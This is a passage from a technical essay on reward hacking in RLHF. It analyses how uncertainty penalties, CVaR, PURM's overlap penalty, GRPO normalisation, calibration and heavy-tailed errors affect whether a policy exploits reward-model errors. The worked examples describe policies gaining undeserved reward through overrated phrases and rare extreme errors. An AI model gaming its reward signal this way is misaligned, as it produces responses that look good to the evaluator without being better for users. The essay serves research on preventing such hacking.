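| Response B | 4.00 | 5.80 |

The effective rewards of A and B are equal when $\beta$ is 1.875. If the starting model wrote A and B equally often, the best policy at $\beta = 1$ would write A 2.4 times as often as B, whereas a policy trained on the means would write B 2.7 times as often as A. At $\beta = 10$ the effective rewards favour B, but the KL penalty is so strong that the best policy would write B only 8% more often than A.

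In these figures, $\beta$ limits both how far the policy can move from the starting model and how far the adversary can move from the reward model's distribution. Hahami and colleagues use the same value for both for simplicity and note that the two need not be equal. Sharing the value makes some sense, because a policy with more freedom to search for errors is then scored more pessimistically. But the resulting penalty can be very severe. At $\beta = 0.1$, B's standard deviation of 2 lowers its effective reward by 20 points to −14, so the policy would practically never write it.

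Because the coefficient is tied to $\beta$, it can no longer be tuned separately to compensate for badly calibrated spreads. An earlier ensemble rule subtracts $\lambda$ times the variance, and Hahami and colleagues suggest that tuning $\lambda$ may have done this. With the coefficient fixed at $1/(2\beta)$, a standard deviation twice as large as it should be makes the deduction four times too large. Their paper contains derivations and an illustration but no training runs, so it gives a reason for this coefficient but no evidence that policies trained with it hack less.

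### Lopsided distributions

The normal formula is convenient, but the ten scores above are far from normal. Their variance is 10.24, which gives these results:

| | Exact formula | Normal approximation |
|---|---|---|
| $\beta = 10$ | 3.81 | 3.89 |
| $\beta = 0.5$ | −1.20 | −5.84 |

At $\beta = 0.5$ the approximation falls below −2, the lowest score any of the ten models gave, so no reweighted average of the ten scores could equal it. The usual sample variance, which divides by nine instead of ten, lowers the approximation further, to −6.98.

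The normal formula keeps the first two terms of an infinite series. The next term is $\kappa_3/(6\beta^2)$, where $\kappa_3$ measures how lopsided the distribution is and is negative when the long tail is on the low side. For the ten scores, $\kappa_3$ is about −49. At $\beta = 10$, the term subtracts 0.08 and brings the approximation to 3.81, in line with the exact value. At $\beta = 0.5$, it subtracts a further 33 points and makes the approximation much worse. A few extra terms therefore help only where the first approximation was already close.

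The normal approximation also lowers the reward when a few models score a response unusually high. Suppose the policy finds a phrase that exploits an error in one of ten reward models, so that this model scores the response 2 while the other nine score it 0. The mean reward is 0.2. At $\beta = 0.5$, the exact formula gives 0.05, which barely rewards the phrase, while the normal approximation gives −0.16 and trains the policy to avoid it. This penalty is useful unless the high score reflects a real improvement that the other nine models fail to detect.

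Hahami and colleagues nevertheless recommend the normal approximation as the default for small ensembles. With five models, the estimated variance already has a relative error of about 71%, and estimates of the later terms are worse. The exact formula depends heavily on low scores, and five models may not produce one, so its estimate is too high on average. This bias grows with $\sigma/\beta$. Where strong pessimism matters most, the exact formula therefore tends to give too high a value, while the normal approximation can give one lower than any model's score.

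### The same distribution as a bonus

Nothing in a reward distribution requires pessimism. Hahami and colleagues also derive an optimistic rule by treating the choice of a response as a problem of Bayesian inference. They let the probability that a response is optimal be proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, average this over the possible rewards, and multiply by the starting model's probability for the response. The resulting policy is the one that KL-penalised training would produce with the effective reward

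$$\tilde r_{\text{opt}} = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_p\!\left[e^{r/\beta}\right]$$

The exponential curves upwards, so a reward two points above the mean adds more than a reward two points below it takes away. Uncertainty therefore raises the effective reward, which for a normal distribution is $\mu + \sigma^2/2\beta$. At $\beta = 1$, the effective reward is now 5.13 for response A and 8.00 for response B. If the initial policy produced them equally often, the trained policy would produce B about 18 times as often as A.

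A bonus for uncertainty makes sense when people will judge the new responses and correct the reward model, since it directs the search to where the model has most to learn. During ordinary training the reward model stays fixed, so the same bonus rewards the policy for finding responses that the model cannot assess. *CurveRL* (2026), which studies training for reasoning tasks, describes a related family of risk-seeking objectives that put exponentially more weight on high-reward responses, and argues that which objective is preferable depends on the specific design goal. If a developer's goal is to avoid overrated responses, a deduction for uncertainty suits it better than a bonus.

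### Exponential utility, quantiles and CVaR

Dorka's risk-averse training uses a formula close to the pessimistic one. He applies the utility $-e^{-\lambda r}$ to each of QRM's 19 quantiles and averages the results, so the policy update receives

$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[-e^{-\lambda r}\right]$$

*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026) links the two through the certainty equivalent, the guaranteed amount whose utility equals the expected utility of an uncertain reward. For exponential utility, the certainty equivalent is Hahami and colleagues' pessimistic reward with $\beta$ equal to $1/\lambda$. Ranking responses by expected exponential utility therefore gives the same order as ranking them by pessimistic reward.

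Dorka, however, trains on the utility itself, without converting it back to a certainty equivalent. Suppose $\lambda$ is 5 and rewards run from 0 to 1. A certain reward of 0.6 has a utility of −0.05. An even chance of 0.2 or 1.0 has the same mean but a utility of −0.19, equivalent to a certain reward of only 0.33. This penalty for uncertainty is intended, but the utility also changes the value of rewards that are certain. Improving a response's reward from 0 to 0.2 raises its utility by 0.63, while improving it from 0.8 to 1.0 raises its utility by 0.012, about 55 times less.

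A scalar model would also produce that second effect if a developer passed its scores through the same curve, and the effect could itself limit hacking by leaving little to gain from very high scores. Dorka compares policies trained on the utility with policies trained on the mean, so any difference could come from using the spread, reshaping the reward, or both. Training a third policy on $-e^{-\lambda\mu}$ would separate the two effects.

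The quantiles can also miss rare low rewards, because the lowest of the 19 is the 5% quantile. If a response has a 96% chance of earning 0.8 and a 4% chance of earning 0, every quantile is 0.8, and the calculation treats that reward as certain. With $\lambda$ at 5, the full distribution is worth only as much as a guaranteed reward of 0.57.

A developer could instead use a low quantile directly as the reward. *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024) describes the risk-averse rule in *Distributional Preference Learning* this way. A quantile is easy to understand, but it can change sharply when the chosen level changes slightly, and it doesn't measure how bad the rewards below it are. For the ten scores above, the 0.2 quantile is −2 and the 0.25 quantile is 6. Replacing both scores of −2 with −200 would leave the 0.25 quantile at 6.

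Conditional value at risk (CVaR) averages the worst cases. At a level of 25%, it averages the worst two and a half of the ten scores (both scores of −2 and half of one score of 6), which gives −0.4. At 50% it gives 2.8. For a normal distribution, the 10% CVaR is the mean minus 1.75 standard deviations, which gives 4.12 for response A and 2.49 for response B, whatever the value of $\beta$. Doubling the standard deviation doubles this deduction but would quadruple the variance penalty. Hahami and colleagues suggest CVaR for distributions with very long tails, where a single low score can dominate the exponential formula. Dorka's training run used the exponential utility, and low quantiles appear only in his evaluation, although Hahami and colleagues describe him as optimising them.

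CVaR is also used in language-model training in a way that has little to do with uncertainty in the reward. *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) applies it to the rewards that an existing reward model gives the policy's outputs. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise describes risk-averse RLHF as optimising the average reward over the worst share of responses. This can make terrible answers rarer, but it doesn't protect against overrated ones, because a response that exploits the reward model gets a high score and so never counts among the worst.

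### PURM's overlap penalty

PURM outputs a standard deviation for every response, yet Sun and colleagues don't subtract it. They argue that a spread is large or small only in relation to the differences between rewards. A standard deviation of 10 hardly matters if the neighbouring rewards are 10,000 points away, while a standard deviation of 1 matters a great deal if they are 1 point away. So they measure how much a response's reward distribution overlaps with those of other responses, using the Bhattacharyya coefficient, which is 1 for identical distributions and close to 0 for distributions that are far apart:

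$$\mathrm{BC} = \sqrt{\frac{2\sigma_1\sigma_2}{v}}\; e^{-d^2/(4v)}$$

where $d$ is the difference between the two means and $v$ is the sum of the two variances.

The uncertainty $u$ of a response is the average overlap between its reward distribution and those of many other responses. The policy update uses $\mu - \lambda u$ as the reward, where $\mu$ is the mean of the response's distribution. Sun and colleagues set the weight $\lambda$ to 10.

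This measures how easily one could confuse the response's reward with the rewards of other responses, which is a different thing from how wrong the reward might be. The following figures are a calculation from the published formula, not a result from their experiments. Suppose every other response has a reward distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1:

| Mean | Standard deviation | Overlap | Penalty | Effective reward |
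|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 10.0 | −10.0 |
| 0 | 3 | 0.77 | 7.7 | −7.7 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.14 | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.52 | 5.2 | −1.2 |
| −4 | 1 | 0.14 | 1.4 | −5.4 |

An ordinary response receives the full penalty, while a response that scores four points higher receives about a seventh of it, so the gap between them grows from 4 points to more than 12. If the high score is an error, the penalty increases the incentive to exploit it. The response at −4 also has a higher reward than the ordinary one after the penalty, although the reward model scores it much lower. The penalty is smaller for narrower distributions among high-scoring responses, but larger for them among ordinary responses.

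This case exaggerates the size of the effect. In the training run that Sun and colleagues plot, the average overlap stayed between roughly 0.04 and 0.14, which means a typical penalty of 0.4 to 1.4 points. Overlaps are this low when the means are widely scattered compared with the individual standard deviations. Suppose every response has a standard deviation of 1 and the means follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 20. A response in the middle then has an overlap of 0.10 and a penalty of 1.0 point, and one whose mean is two standard deviations (40 points) above the middle has a penalty of 0.14. Doubling the standard deviation of the middle response raises its penalty to 1.4. Under these more realistic conditions, a wider distribution does increase the penalty, as it should if the penalty is pessimistic. But the high outlier is still penalized less than an ordinary response,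 even if its standard deviation is also doubled.

The comparison set changes as the policy learns. In the April 2025 version of the paper, Sun and colleagues apply the penalty from the hundredth training step and compare each response with up to 10,000 of the most recent samples. Suppose, as in the simple case, that a policy discovers responses with a mean of 4. At first, few recent samples resemble them, so their penalty is small. Once they make up half the window, they overlap with as many samples as the old responses do, and both kinds lose 5.7 points. At 90% of the window, the new responses lose 9.1 points and the old ones 2.2, so the old ones have the higher effective reward, −2.2 compared with −5.1. A response with a mean of 8 would lose only 1.2 points and have a much higher effective reward than either. The penalty therefore encourages the policy to move away from its current responses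 and try ones with unusual scores. This may prevent the policy from settling on one hack, but it can also lead the policy to another.

The window also mixes responses to different prompts. Ordinary preference data compare responses to the same prompt, so adding 5 to the score of every response to one prompt would leave PURM's training loss unchanged. But it would move those scores away from the rest of the window and reduce the responses' penalty. Part of the measured uncertainty may therefore reflect an arbitrary offset in a prompt's scores rather than the reward model's ability to evaluate the responses.

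The training code printed in the same version raises a separate doubt about $\sigma$. The paper's formula takes the logarithm of the average predicted preference, but the code averages the logarithms. Spread reduces the loss on a wrongly ranked pair under the formula, but under the code it raises the loss on every comparison, whether the ranking is right or wrong, so training always pushes $\sigma$ down. For example, with the code, a combined standard deviation of 2 increases the loss on a pair ranked wrongly by one point from 1.31 to about 1.6. If the experiments used the code as printed, the overlaps would mostly reflect differences between the means.

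### What normalisation does to a penalty

Even a well-chosen penalty can change before it reaches the policy's weights. In GRPO, the policy writes a group of responses to the same prompt and the training program converts each reward $r_i$ into an advantage, which *Confidence Before Answering* (2026) writes as

$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{group mean}}{\text{group standard deviation} + \epsilon}$$

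where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The group's standard deviation measures how much the responses' rewards differ from one another, and has nothing to do with the spread that a reward model predicts for each response.

Subtracting the group mean removes any penalty that all the responses share. If a prompt is unfamiliar and the reward model's uncertainty is the same for every response, each response loses the same amount and the update is the same as without a penalty. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that this subtraction matches RLOO's comparison with the other responses up to a constant factor, so RLOO removes a shared penalty too. A shared penalty also leaves the ideal KL-penalised policy unchanged, since that policy depends only on the differences between responses to a prompt. An uncertainty penalty can therefore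 steer a policy towards the safer of two responses, but it can't make the policy learn less from a prompt on which every response is doubtful.

Dividing by the group's standard deviation causes more trouble because it makes the effect of a penalty depend on the other rewards in the group. Suppose four responses have mean rewards of 0, 0, 10 and 10, and one of the responses with a reward of 10 loses 1 point for uncertainty. After normalisation, the advantages of the two higher-scoring responses differ by 0.21. If all four responses instead have equal mean rewards and one loses 0.01 points, its advantage is 2.31 below the others'. The second penalty is a hundred times smaller but has eleven times the effect, because the rewards in that group are otherwise equal.

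*The Overthinker's DIET* (2025) derives this distortion for a penalty on long answers. Normalising the combined reward suppresses the penalty most on problems of intermediate difficulty, where the main reward varies most because some answers are right and others wrong. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) examines the opposite extreme, in which an AI agent fails every attempt and the main reward is therefore the same for all of them. Small extra rewards then determine the update. Varying their weight over a tenfold range produced no trend in their size after normalisation, and training collapsed at every setting. Neither paper studies uncertainty penalties, but the same arithmetic applies to them.

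Dividing by the group's standard deviation also breaks the connection between Hahami and colleagues' rule and $\beta$. The rule's coefficient, $1/(2\beta)$, is meant for an objective equal to the reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence. If the rewards in a group have a standard deviation of 0.1, the division makes every difference between them ten times as large, which has the same effect as cutting $\beta$ to a tenth of its stated value for that prompt. The policy then has far more freedom to move than the developer allowed for when calculating the pessimism.

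GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation can also amplify the errors that a penalty is meant to contain. When several answers are about equally good, much of the variation in their scores is noise from the reward model, and the division enlarges this noise to the size of a real difference. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) makes this argument for Bradley-Terry rewards and reports that removing the division improved both win rates and the diversity of the answers. If rewards are drawn at random from a distribution, the division also shrinks the useful part of each advantage. If the mean rewards in a group have a standard deviation of 1 and each draw adds noise with a standard deviation of 2, the group's standard deviation rises to about 2.2, and the useful part shrinks by more than half. Sampling under GRPO therefore makes learning on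 uncertain prompts weaker as well as noisier. The weaker learning is a crude form of caution that RLOO would not provide, because it does not divide by the standard deviation.

Scaling across the whole batch avoids most of these problems. PPO programs commonly standardise advantages over a batch of many prompts, and *ViRA* (2026) shows for its own method that dividing by a single batch-wide number keeps advantages proportional to the differences in reward. A one-point penalty then cancels a one-point gain on every prompt. The scale can still change the balance with the KL penalty if the program applies that penalty separately. Normalising the mean and the uncertainty penalty separately before adding them is less suitable, because it would give trivial differences in spread as much influence as large ones. *RVPO* (2026) describes this approach for training with several rewards, where it prevents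 the reward with the largest scale from dominating.

The effect of an uncertainty estimate also depends on whether it is applied before or after GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. If a developer multiplies every reward in a group by the same confidence factor, say 0.2 for an unfamiliar prompt, the division cancels it. Multiplying the advantages by 0.2 after normalisation would preserve the factor and reduce what the policy learns from that prompt. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) combines a quantile reward model with an uncertainty-aware version of GRPO, and the order matters in any such combination.

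## Does the spread show the errors a policy would exploit?

Deducting reward for uncertainty protects against reward hacking only if the spread is wide on the responses that the reward model overrates. If the spread is narrow there, the policy keeps nearly all of its undeserved reward. Researchers have mostly tested whether the spread grows when the labels are noisy or the data unfamiliar, which is an easier test.

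### Reversed labels and unfamiliar data

In the April 2025 version of their paper, Sun and colleagues tested PURM's uncertainty in two ways. In the first test, they swapped the winner and loser labels in a chosen share of the training comparisons, trained a reward model on each version of the data, and measured its average uncertainty on RewardBench. The uncertainty rose until half the labels were swapped, then fell. This makes sense because a dataset with every label swapped is as consistent as the original, so a model trained on it should also have low uncertainty, even though its preferences are reversed.

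They then tested PURM on five datasets from outside its training set: two of mathematics problems, one of legal questions, one in Chinese and one in Japanese. Its average uncertainty was 0.031 on familiar chat data and ranged from 0.046 (Chinese) to 0.065 (Japanese) on the five datasets, an increase of 48% to 110%. In a later version of the paper, the uncertainty of the ensemble and multi-head baselines differed little between familiar and unfamiliar data.

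These results reveal less about the predicted standard deviations than they seem to. PURM's uncertainty is the average overlap between reward distributions, and the overlap also rises when the means move closer together, which noisy labels cause in any reward model. Suppose 90% of annotators prefer one response to another, and a reward model gives every response a standard deviation of 1 whatever the data. If its means fit the labels as ordinary Bradley-Terry scores would, they change like this:

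| Labels reversed | Labels favouring the first response | Difference in means | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 2.20 | 0.55 |
| 25% | 70% | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 1.00 |
| 75% | 30% | −0.85 | 0.91 |
| 100% | 10% | −2.20 | 0.55 |

The overlap rises and falls as it did in the experiment, even though the standard deviation never changes. Something similar could explain the second test, since a model that can't distinguish good legal answers from bad ones will give them similar means. Similar means do indicate ignorance, but a scalar reward model would produce them too. Reporting the average $\sigma$ alongside the overlap would have shown whether the overlap came from closer means or wider distributions.

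Both tests also average over whole datasets. During training, a policy drifts towards longer, more flattering or more cautious answers to the same prompts rather than switching from English to Japanese. The spread has to show which of these answers the reward model overrates.

The closest evidence comes from the PPO run in which Sun and colleagues tracked PURM's uncertainty. Overall, the uncertainty rose and then declined, with a sharp drop between steps 200 and 300, when the reward was climbing fastest. They take the drop as a sign that the policy had found an effective way of responding. It could also result from the overlap formula, because responses with much higher scores overlap little with the older ones in the comparison window. The later decline is also hard to interpret, since the penalty trains the policy to produce responses with low measured uncertainty, whether or not their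 scores are accurate. Sun and colleagues put the start of reward hacking in this run at around step 3,000. They don't report a rise in uncertainty at about that point, which would have been a useful warning.

### Calibration on held-out responses

*RewardUQ* compares four estimates of epistemic uncertainty on RewardBench. Two are ensembles, one of small networks on top of a shared language model and one of low-rank adapters, which are small sets of weights added throughout the model. The third uses dropout, switching off random parts of a network on each pass and measuring how much the reward varies. The fourth is the Bayesian last layer, which did best in most settings but did worse than the ensemble of small networks when both were trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset of AI-rated answers.

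All four methods were fairly well calibrated on the two model sizes that the researchers examined closely. Predicted preference probabilities differed from the observed rates by less than 10 percentage points on average, and the upper and lower bounds were wrong by less than one point. The error on the bounds is easy to keep low by making them very wide, because a bound counts as wrong only if the observed rate lies beyond it. The researchers' main ranking therefore also rewards a model for being confident when it is right. Larger models gained less on that ranking than one might expect, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

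*RewardUQ* also adds a term to the loss that keeps each ensemble member's scores centred on zero. Without it, the ensemble's spread can be meaningless. Only score differences affect the Bradley-Terry loss, so two members that agree on every comparison can still differ by five points on every response. The standard deviation would then be large even though the members agree about which responses are better.

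The researchers left out reinforcement learning so they could judge the uncertainty estimates without the complications of a training run. Their comparison therefore doesn't show which method would widen its bounds on the responses that a policy finds.

*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* uses conformal prediction, which adjusts a model's intervals until they cover the right share of known cases. Its method, UARM, predicts quantiles of a response's rating. Then, for each response in a held-out fifth of the training data, it tries the narrowest gap between neighbouring quantiles, then the narrowest run of two adjacent gaps, then three, and so on until the interval includes the actual rating. For new responses, it uses the number of gaps that was enough for 90% of the held-out ones. If the new responses come from the same source as the held-out ones, their intervals will contain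 the actual rating at least 90% of the time, even if the quantile predictions were poor.

To test it, the researchers kept the half of the test responses with the narrowest intervals and measured how well UARM predicted their ratings. On UltraFeedback, UARM explained 79% of the variance in ratings. The best rival explained 77% on its own most certain half, and a model without uncertainty estimates explained 56% on a random half. On HelpSteer, another set of rated answers, the figures were 54%, 53% and 36%. Narrow intervals seem to mark the more predictable ratings, but part of the gain could come from better predictions overall. Comparing UARM's most certain half with a random half of its own predictions would have separated these two effects. In the abstract, the researchers also claim less reward hacking, but the experiments in the main text are all offline, and they leave broader tests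 of policy training to future work.

All these measures treat overestimates and underestimates alike, whereas a policy gains only from overestimates. Like the accuracy benchmarks, they also use responses that didn't come from a policy trained against the reward model. The most direct test for hacking would sample responses from a policy after training, score them with a gold evaluator, and check whether the spread is widest where the proxy reward is most inflated. PURM's uncertainty curve uses responses from a trained policy but doesn't compare each response's uncertainty with its error.

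### When the spread records disagreement

Learning a reward distribution from comparisons was originally a response to disagreement between people. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan and colleagues observe that annotators' choices depend on factors the data don't record, such as their income, their expertise or the instructions they received, which they call hidden context. They prove that, with hidden context, ordinary preference learning ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that orders options by their average chance of beating the alternatives. This ranking can differ from the one that would benefit people most on average.

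Suppose a recipe comes in two versions, with and without an allergy warning. The warning makes the recipe 10 points better for 20% of users and 1 point worse for the other 80%, who find it a slight nuisance. On average the warning adds 1.2 points. But 80% of annotators prefer the version without it, so a Bradley-Terry model scores that version 1.39 points higher. Collecting more comparisons from the same people would not correct the error.

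The spread of a distributional model can correctly show that opinion on the warning is divided, but a pessimistic rule may then lead to a worse choice. The version with the warning has the more variable reward, so the rule lowers a score that was already too low.

The jailbreak test in the same paper, in which the risk-averse rule lowered the jailbreak rate, had a better result because the disagreement was between helpfulness and harmlessness. An answer that assists with a dangerous request scores well on the first and badly on the second, so its distribution is wide and its low end is the part that matters. The result was an early sign that the spread can be useful, but the researchers knew this kind of conflict was in the data. Dorka's QRM also models aleatoric uncertainty, and its distribution is not guaranteed to widen on a strange response that no one has rated.

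### The optimizer's curse

Even a reward model whose spread exactly matched the size of its errors would overrate the responses that training selects, as in the earlier best-of-ten example. Smith and Winkler called this effect the optimizer's curse in a 2006 paper on decision analysis.

Suppose the true quality of responses follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The reward model's score is the quality plus an independent normal error with mean 0 and variance 1, so the scores have variance 2. The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 3.24, so the highest score among 1,000 responses averages $3.24 \times \sqrt{2}$, or about 4.6. Because quality accounts for half the variance of the scores, it makes up half of any given score on average. The response with the highest score therefore has an average true quality of about 2.3.

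| Responses sampled | Best score | True quality of that response |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 |

With errors like these, more optimisation increases both the overestimate and the true quality. True quality falls only under other conditions, such as when errors are unusually large or favour bad responses.

Selecting responses by score also spoils calibration, even before the policy changes. An interval of 1.96 either side of the score contains the true quality of 95% of all responses. For the highest-scoring response out of 1,000, it contains the true quality only about a third of the time, because it is centred on 4.6 when the true quality is usually near 2.3. The guarantee behind UARM has the same weakness, since it holds for a response drawn at random but not for one picked for its high score.

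Halving every score fixes the estimate but doesn't change the ranking, so best-of-n sampling returns the same response, which is still worth 2.3. Correcting for uncertainty can change the choice only if the uncertainty differs between responses. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 responses are familiar, with errors of standard deviation 0.5, and 500 are unusual, with errors of standard deviation 2. The highest score will nearly always belong to an unusual response, at about 6.8, but that response is worth only 1.4 on average. The right correction multiplies each score by $1/(1+\sigma^2)$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the error. This factor is 0.8 for familiar responses and 0.2 for unusual ones. The highest corrected score then usually belongs to a familiar response that is worth 2.7.

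The mean of a proper Bayesian distribution would already include this correction, so subtracting a further penalty would reduce risk but also lower the average quality of the chosen response. Reward models probably come close to the corrected mean on kinds of response that are common in their training data, because scores that ran too high would increase the training loss. On rare kinds, training does little to lower an inflated score, so pessimism is needed to lower it. But pessimism only roughly approximates the correction. In the example, the correction takes 4.8 points off an unusual response with a score of 6 and 1.6 points off one with a score of 2, while a variance penalty takes the same amount off both.

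The variance penalty fits KL-penalised training better than it fits best-of-n sampling. The best policy multiplies each response's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, so a group of responses with larger errors gains total probability, because its overrated responses gain more than its underrated ones lose. If the errors are normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, that factor averages $e^{\sigma^2/2\beta^2}$. If two groups have the same true quality and are equally common at the start, but their errors have standard deviations of 0.2 and 1, then at $\beta = 0.5$ the trained policy will write the noisier group nearly seven times as often. Subtracting $\sigma^2/2\beta$ from each score, as Hahami and colleagues' rule does, cancels this advantage exactly.

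If true quality has variance 1 within each group, it rises by 2 points on average with or without the deduction, because the policy favours good responses equally strongly in both groups. The deduction's benefit is that the policy moves less to achieve the same improvement, with the KL divergence falling from about 4.1 to 3.0. Within the noisier group, however, the policy still favours overrated responses just as much as before.

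Even a spread that is the same for every response can help in choosing $\beta$. In *Privacy Without Regret*, Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury (2026) study best-of-n sampling with random noise added to the scores, mainly to protect the annotators' privacy. With many samples, the noise also acts like a KL penalty whose $\beta$ equals the noise scale. If the reward errors are normal, the average overestimate of the chosen response then levels off at the error variance divided by the noise scale, however many responses are sampled. Too much noise wastes the information in the scores. They find that the best noise scale is proportional to the typical size of the errors. It also depends on how far the target policy is from the starting model, a distance that is usually unknown.

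UARM applies nearly the same multiplicative correction to GRPO. It multiplies a response's advantage by

$$\frac{\text{signal variance}}{\text{signal variance} + \text{noise variance of that response}}$$

where the signal variance is the variance of the group's rewards minus the average noise. The researchers' example is a request for a brief tip. A padded answer scores 20 and a good, short one scores 8, while the average of the four answers in the group is 9. Ordinary GRPO gives the padded answer an advantage of +1.66 and the good one −0.15. If the padded answer has a wide interval, UARM shrinks its advantage almost to zero. But the formula still subtracts the ordinary group average, which the padded answer has inflated, so the good answer still has a negative advantage. The printed formula also calculates the noise from the full width of the interval. For a normal distribution it should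 use half the width, so the noise variance comes out four times too large.

### Errors that all the training data support

A reward model can predict the wrong reward with a narrow spread when all the annotators share a habit. If people prefer answers with citations and rarely check them, the comparisons will consistently support a high reward for citations. In the earlier example of a Bayesian last layer, a hundred comparisons reduced the standard deviation of the citation weight from 1 to 0.22. Ten thousand would reduce it to about 0.02. This correctly reflects the growing evidence about what annotators prefer, but it doesn't measure whether the citations are real.

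The spread also fails to reveal the error when a policy takes the habit to an extreme. If the weight on citations is 1, with a standard deviation of 0.02, a policy that adds ten times as many citations gains 10 points with a standard deviation of only 0.2. At $\beta = 0.5$, the variance penalty on that gain is 0.04–0.05.

A single confident error can undo the benefit of searching. In the example with quality and error variances of 1, suppose that one response in a thousand also contains a phrase that adds 20 points to its score and nothing to its quality. Best-of-n sampling then gives:

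| Responses sampled | Quality without the phrase | Quality with the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.3 | 1.0 |

With ten samples, the phrase hardly ever appears. With a thousand, it appears in at least one response 63% of the time, and that response is selected. At $\beta = 0.5$, the reward model would need a standard deviation of about 4.5 on responses containing the phrase to cancel the phrase's 20 points. If annotators reliably liked the phrase, the standard deviation will be far smaller.

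The remedy for this kind of error is different data. Annotators with time to open the citations could supply comparisons in which the better answer has fewer citations. RRM, one of the baselines that Sun and colleagues tested, constructs extra comparisons for a similar purpose. Either approach requires someone to suspect the bias first, and the spread won't reveal it. An ensemble trained on the same labels may share the error, and so may an evaluator with the same preferences.

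### Rare errors of enormous size

The calculations so far mostly assume normal errors, for which very large values are extremely rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this rarity matters under a KL penalty. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, relaxing the penalty lets the best policy reach ever higher true quality. If the errors are heavy-tailed, some policies achieve an enormous proxy reward while staying very close to the starting model, without improving on its true quality.

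The KL penalty allows this because its cost grows with the logarithm of a response's rarity. Suppose a policy devotes 1% of its output to responses with huge errors and leaves the rest alone. Compare normal errors with standard deviation 1 to heavy-tailed errors that exceed $t$ with probability $1/t^2$:

| How rare the responses were at first | KL divergence | Gain in average reward, normal errors | Gain in average reward, heavy-tailed errors |
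|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 0.08 | about 0.05 | at least 10 |
| One in a trillion | 0.22 | about 0.07 | at least 10,000 |

With $\beta$ at 0.1, the KL penalty for the second policy is 0.02 points. No practical value of $\beta$ would make the penalty outweigh a gain of 10,000 points, even though the rewarded responses are no better than average. Raising $\beta$ would only shift the policy toward rarer responses with larger errors.

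Predicting a distribution of rewards doesn't automatically help. A normal distribution can't represent heavy-tailed errors, and a model that fits one to ordinary responses will predict a modest standard deviation. A distribution with an equally heavy tail on the low side can't be used with the exponential rule, because the average of $e^{-r/\beta}$ becomes infinite and every response, good or bad, gets an effective reward of minus infinity.

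Capping the reward is a simpler defence. If no response can score more than 10 points above average, a policy that exploits reward-model errors in 1% of its responses raises its average reward by at most 0.1 points. Some distributional designs already include limits. OPRM's ratings stop at 9, and QRM trains on ratings between 0 and 1, although its linear predictors could go outside that range. A cap doesn't stop a policy from exploiting a common error that reaches the maximum, but it limits the gain from rare errors, so the KL penalty may outweigh it. Capping works equally well on a scalar reward.

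Heavy tails may not be a problem for current reward models. Kwa and colleagues optimised text directly to find extreme scores in open reward models, and the results were consistent with light-tailed errors. They warn that this may not hold for future sources of reward. Light tails also don't rule out errors like the one for the phrase in the earlier example, because an error of 20 points can do a lot of damage even without a heavy tail.

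### Calibration after the policy has moved

A spread that is accurate on the starting model's responses can be wrong on the trained policy's. UARM's guarantee assumes that new responses are exchangeable with (statistically indistinguishable from) the held-out ones. Reinforcement learning breaks this assumption because it is meant to change the model's responses, and the researchers acknowledge that a severe shift may make the intervals less reliable.

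Weighted conformal prediction, one of the baselines in the UARM experiments, can in principle correct for the shift by giving more weight to held-out examples that resemble the new data. If the held-out responses came from the starting model, the weights are easy to calculate, because each is the response's probability under the trained policy divided by its probability under the starting model. But at a KL divergence of 10, the trained policy's typical response is about 22,000 times as probable as it was under the starting model. A held-out set of a few thousand responses will contain few or none like it, so the calibration will depend on a handful of examples.

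Jain and colleagues use an average of the same ratio to measure how well the starting model covers a target policy. They cite a lower bound from earlier work by Huang and colleagues. For any method that uses only samples from the starting model and their proxy scores, there is a case in which the loss relative to the target policy is at least a quarter of the typical reward error on the starting model's responses, times the square root of that average. The same error on those responses therefore allows a larger loss the further the target is from the starting model. The bound describes a worst case, and an actual reward model's errors may cause less loss.

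Training also favours responses whose standard deviation is underestimated, for the same reason that it favours those whose mean is overestimated. The policy update receives the mean minus a deduction based on the variance, so either error can give a response undeserved reward. At $\beta = 0.1$ the deduction is five times the variance. If a response should have a standard deviation of 2 and the model predicts 1, the deduction is 5 instead of 20.

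The usual remedy is to collect comparisons of the current policy's responses and retrain the reward model on them. This is the most direct way to address a lack of data, and the spread can help by showing which responses to label first. In the last-layer example, a hundred comparisons between poems and prose would reduce the standard deviation of the poem weight from 1 to about 0.2 and would also correct the weight. Recalibrating takes less work than retraining, because a few hundred fresh ratings are enough to recompute UARM's interval rule, and the researchers plan an online version. But fresh labels cover only responses from the policy as it was when they were collected. Once training resumes, the policy starts to move away from those responses, so the developer has to keep labelling as long as the policy keeps changing. New labels from the same annotators also won't correct a preference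 that those annotators share.

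## What happened when policies were trained on distributional reward models?

Sun and colleagues trained policies on PURM in two sets of experiments. They used a second reward model as the gold evaluator in the April 2025 version of their paper and an AI judge in a later version. Dorka trained two policies on QRM to compare a risk-averse reward with an ordinary one. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* reports PPO runs on a reward model with uncertain features and weights. Each experiment varied something different, so any gains support different conclusions.

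### PURM, measured by a second reward model

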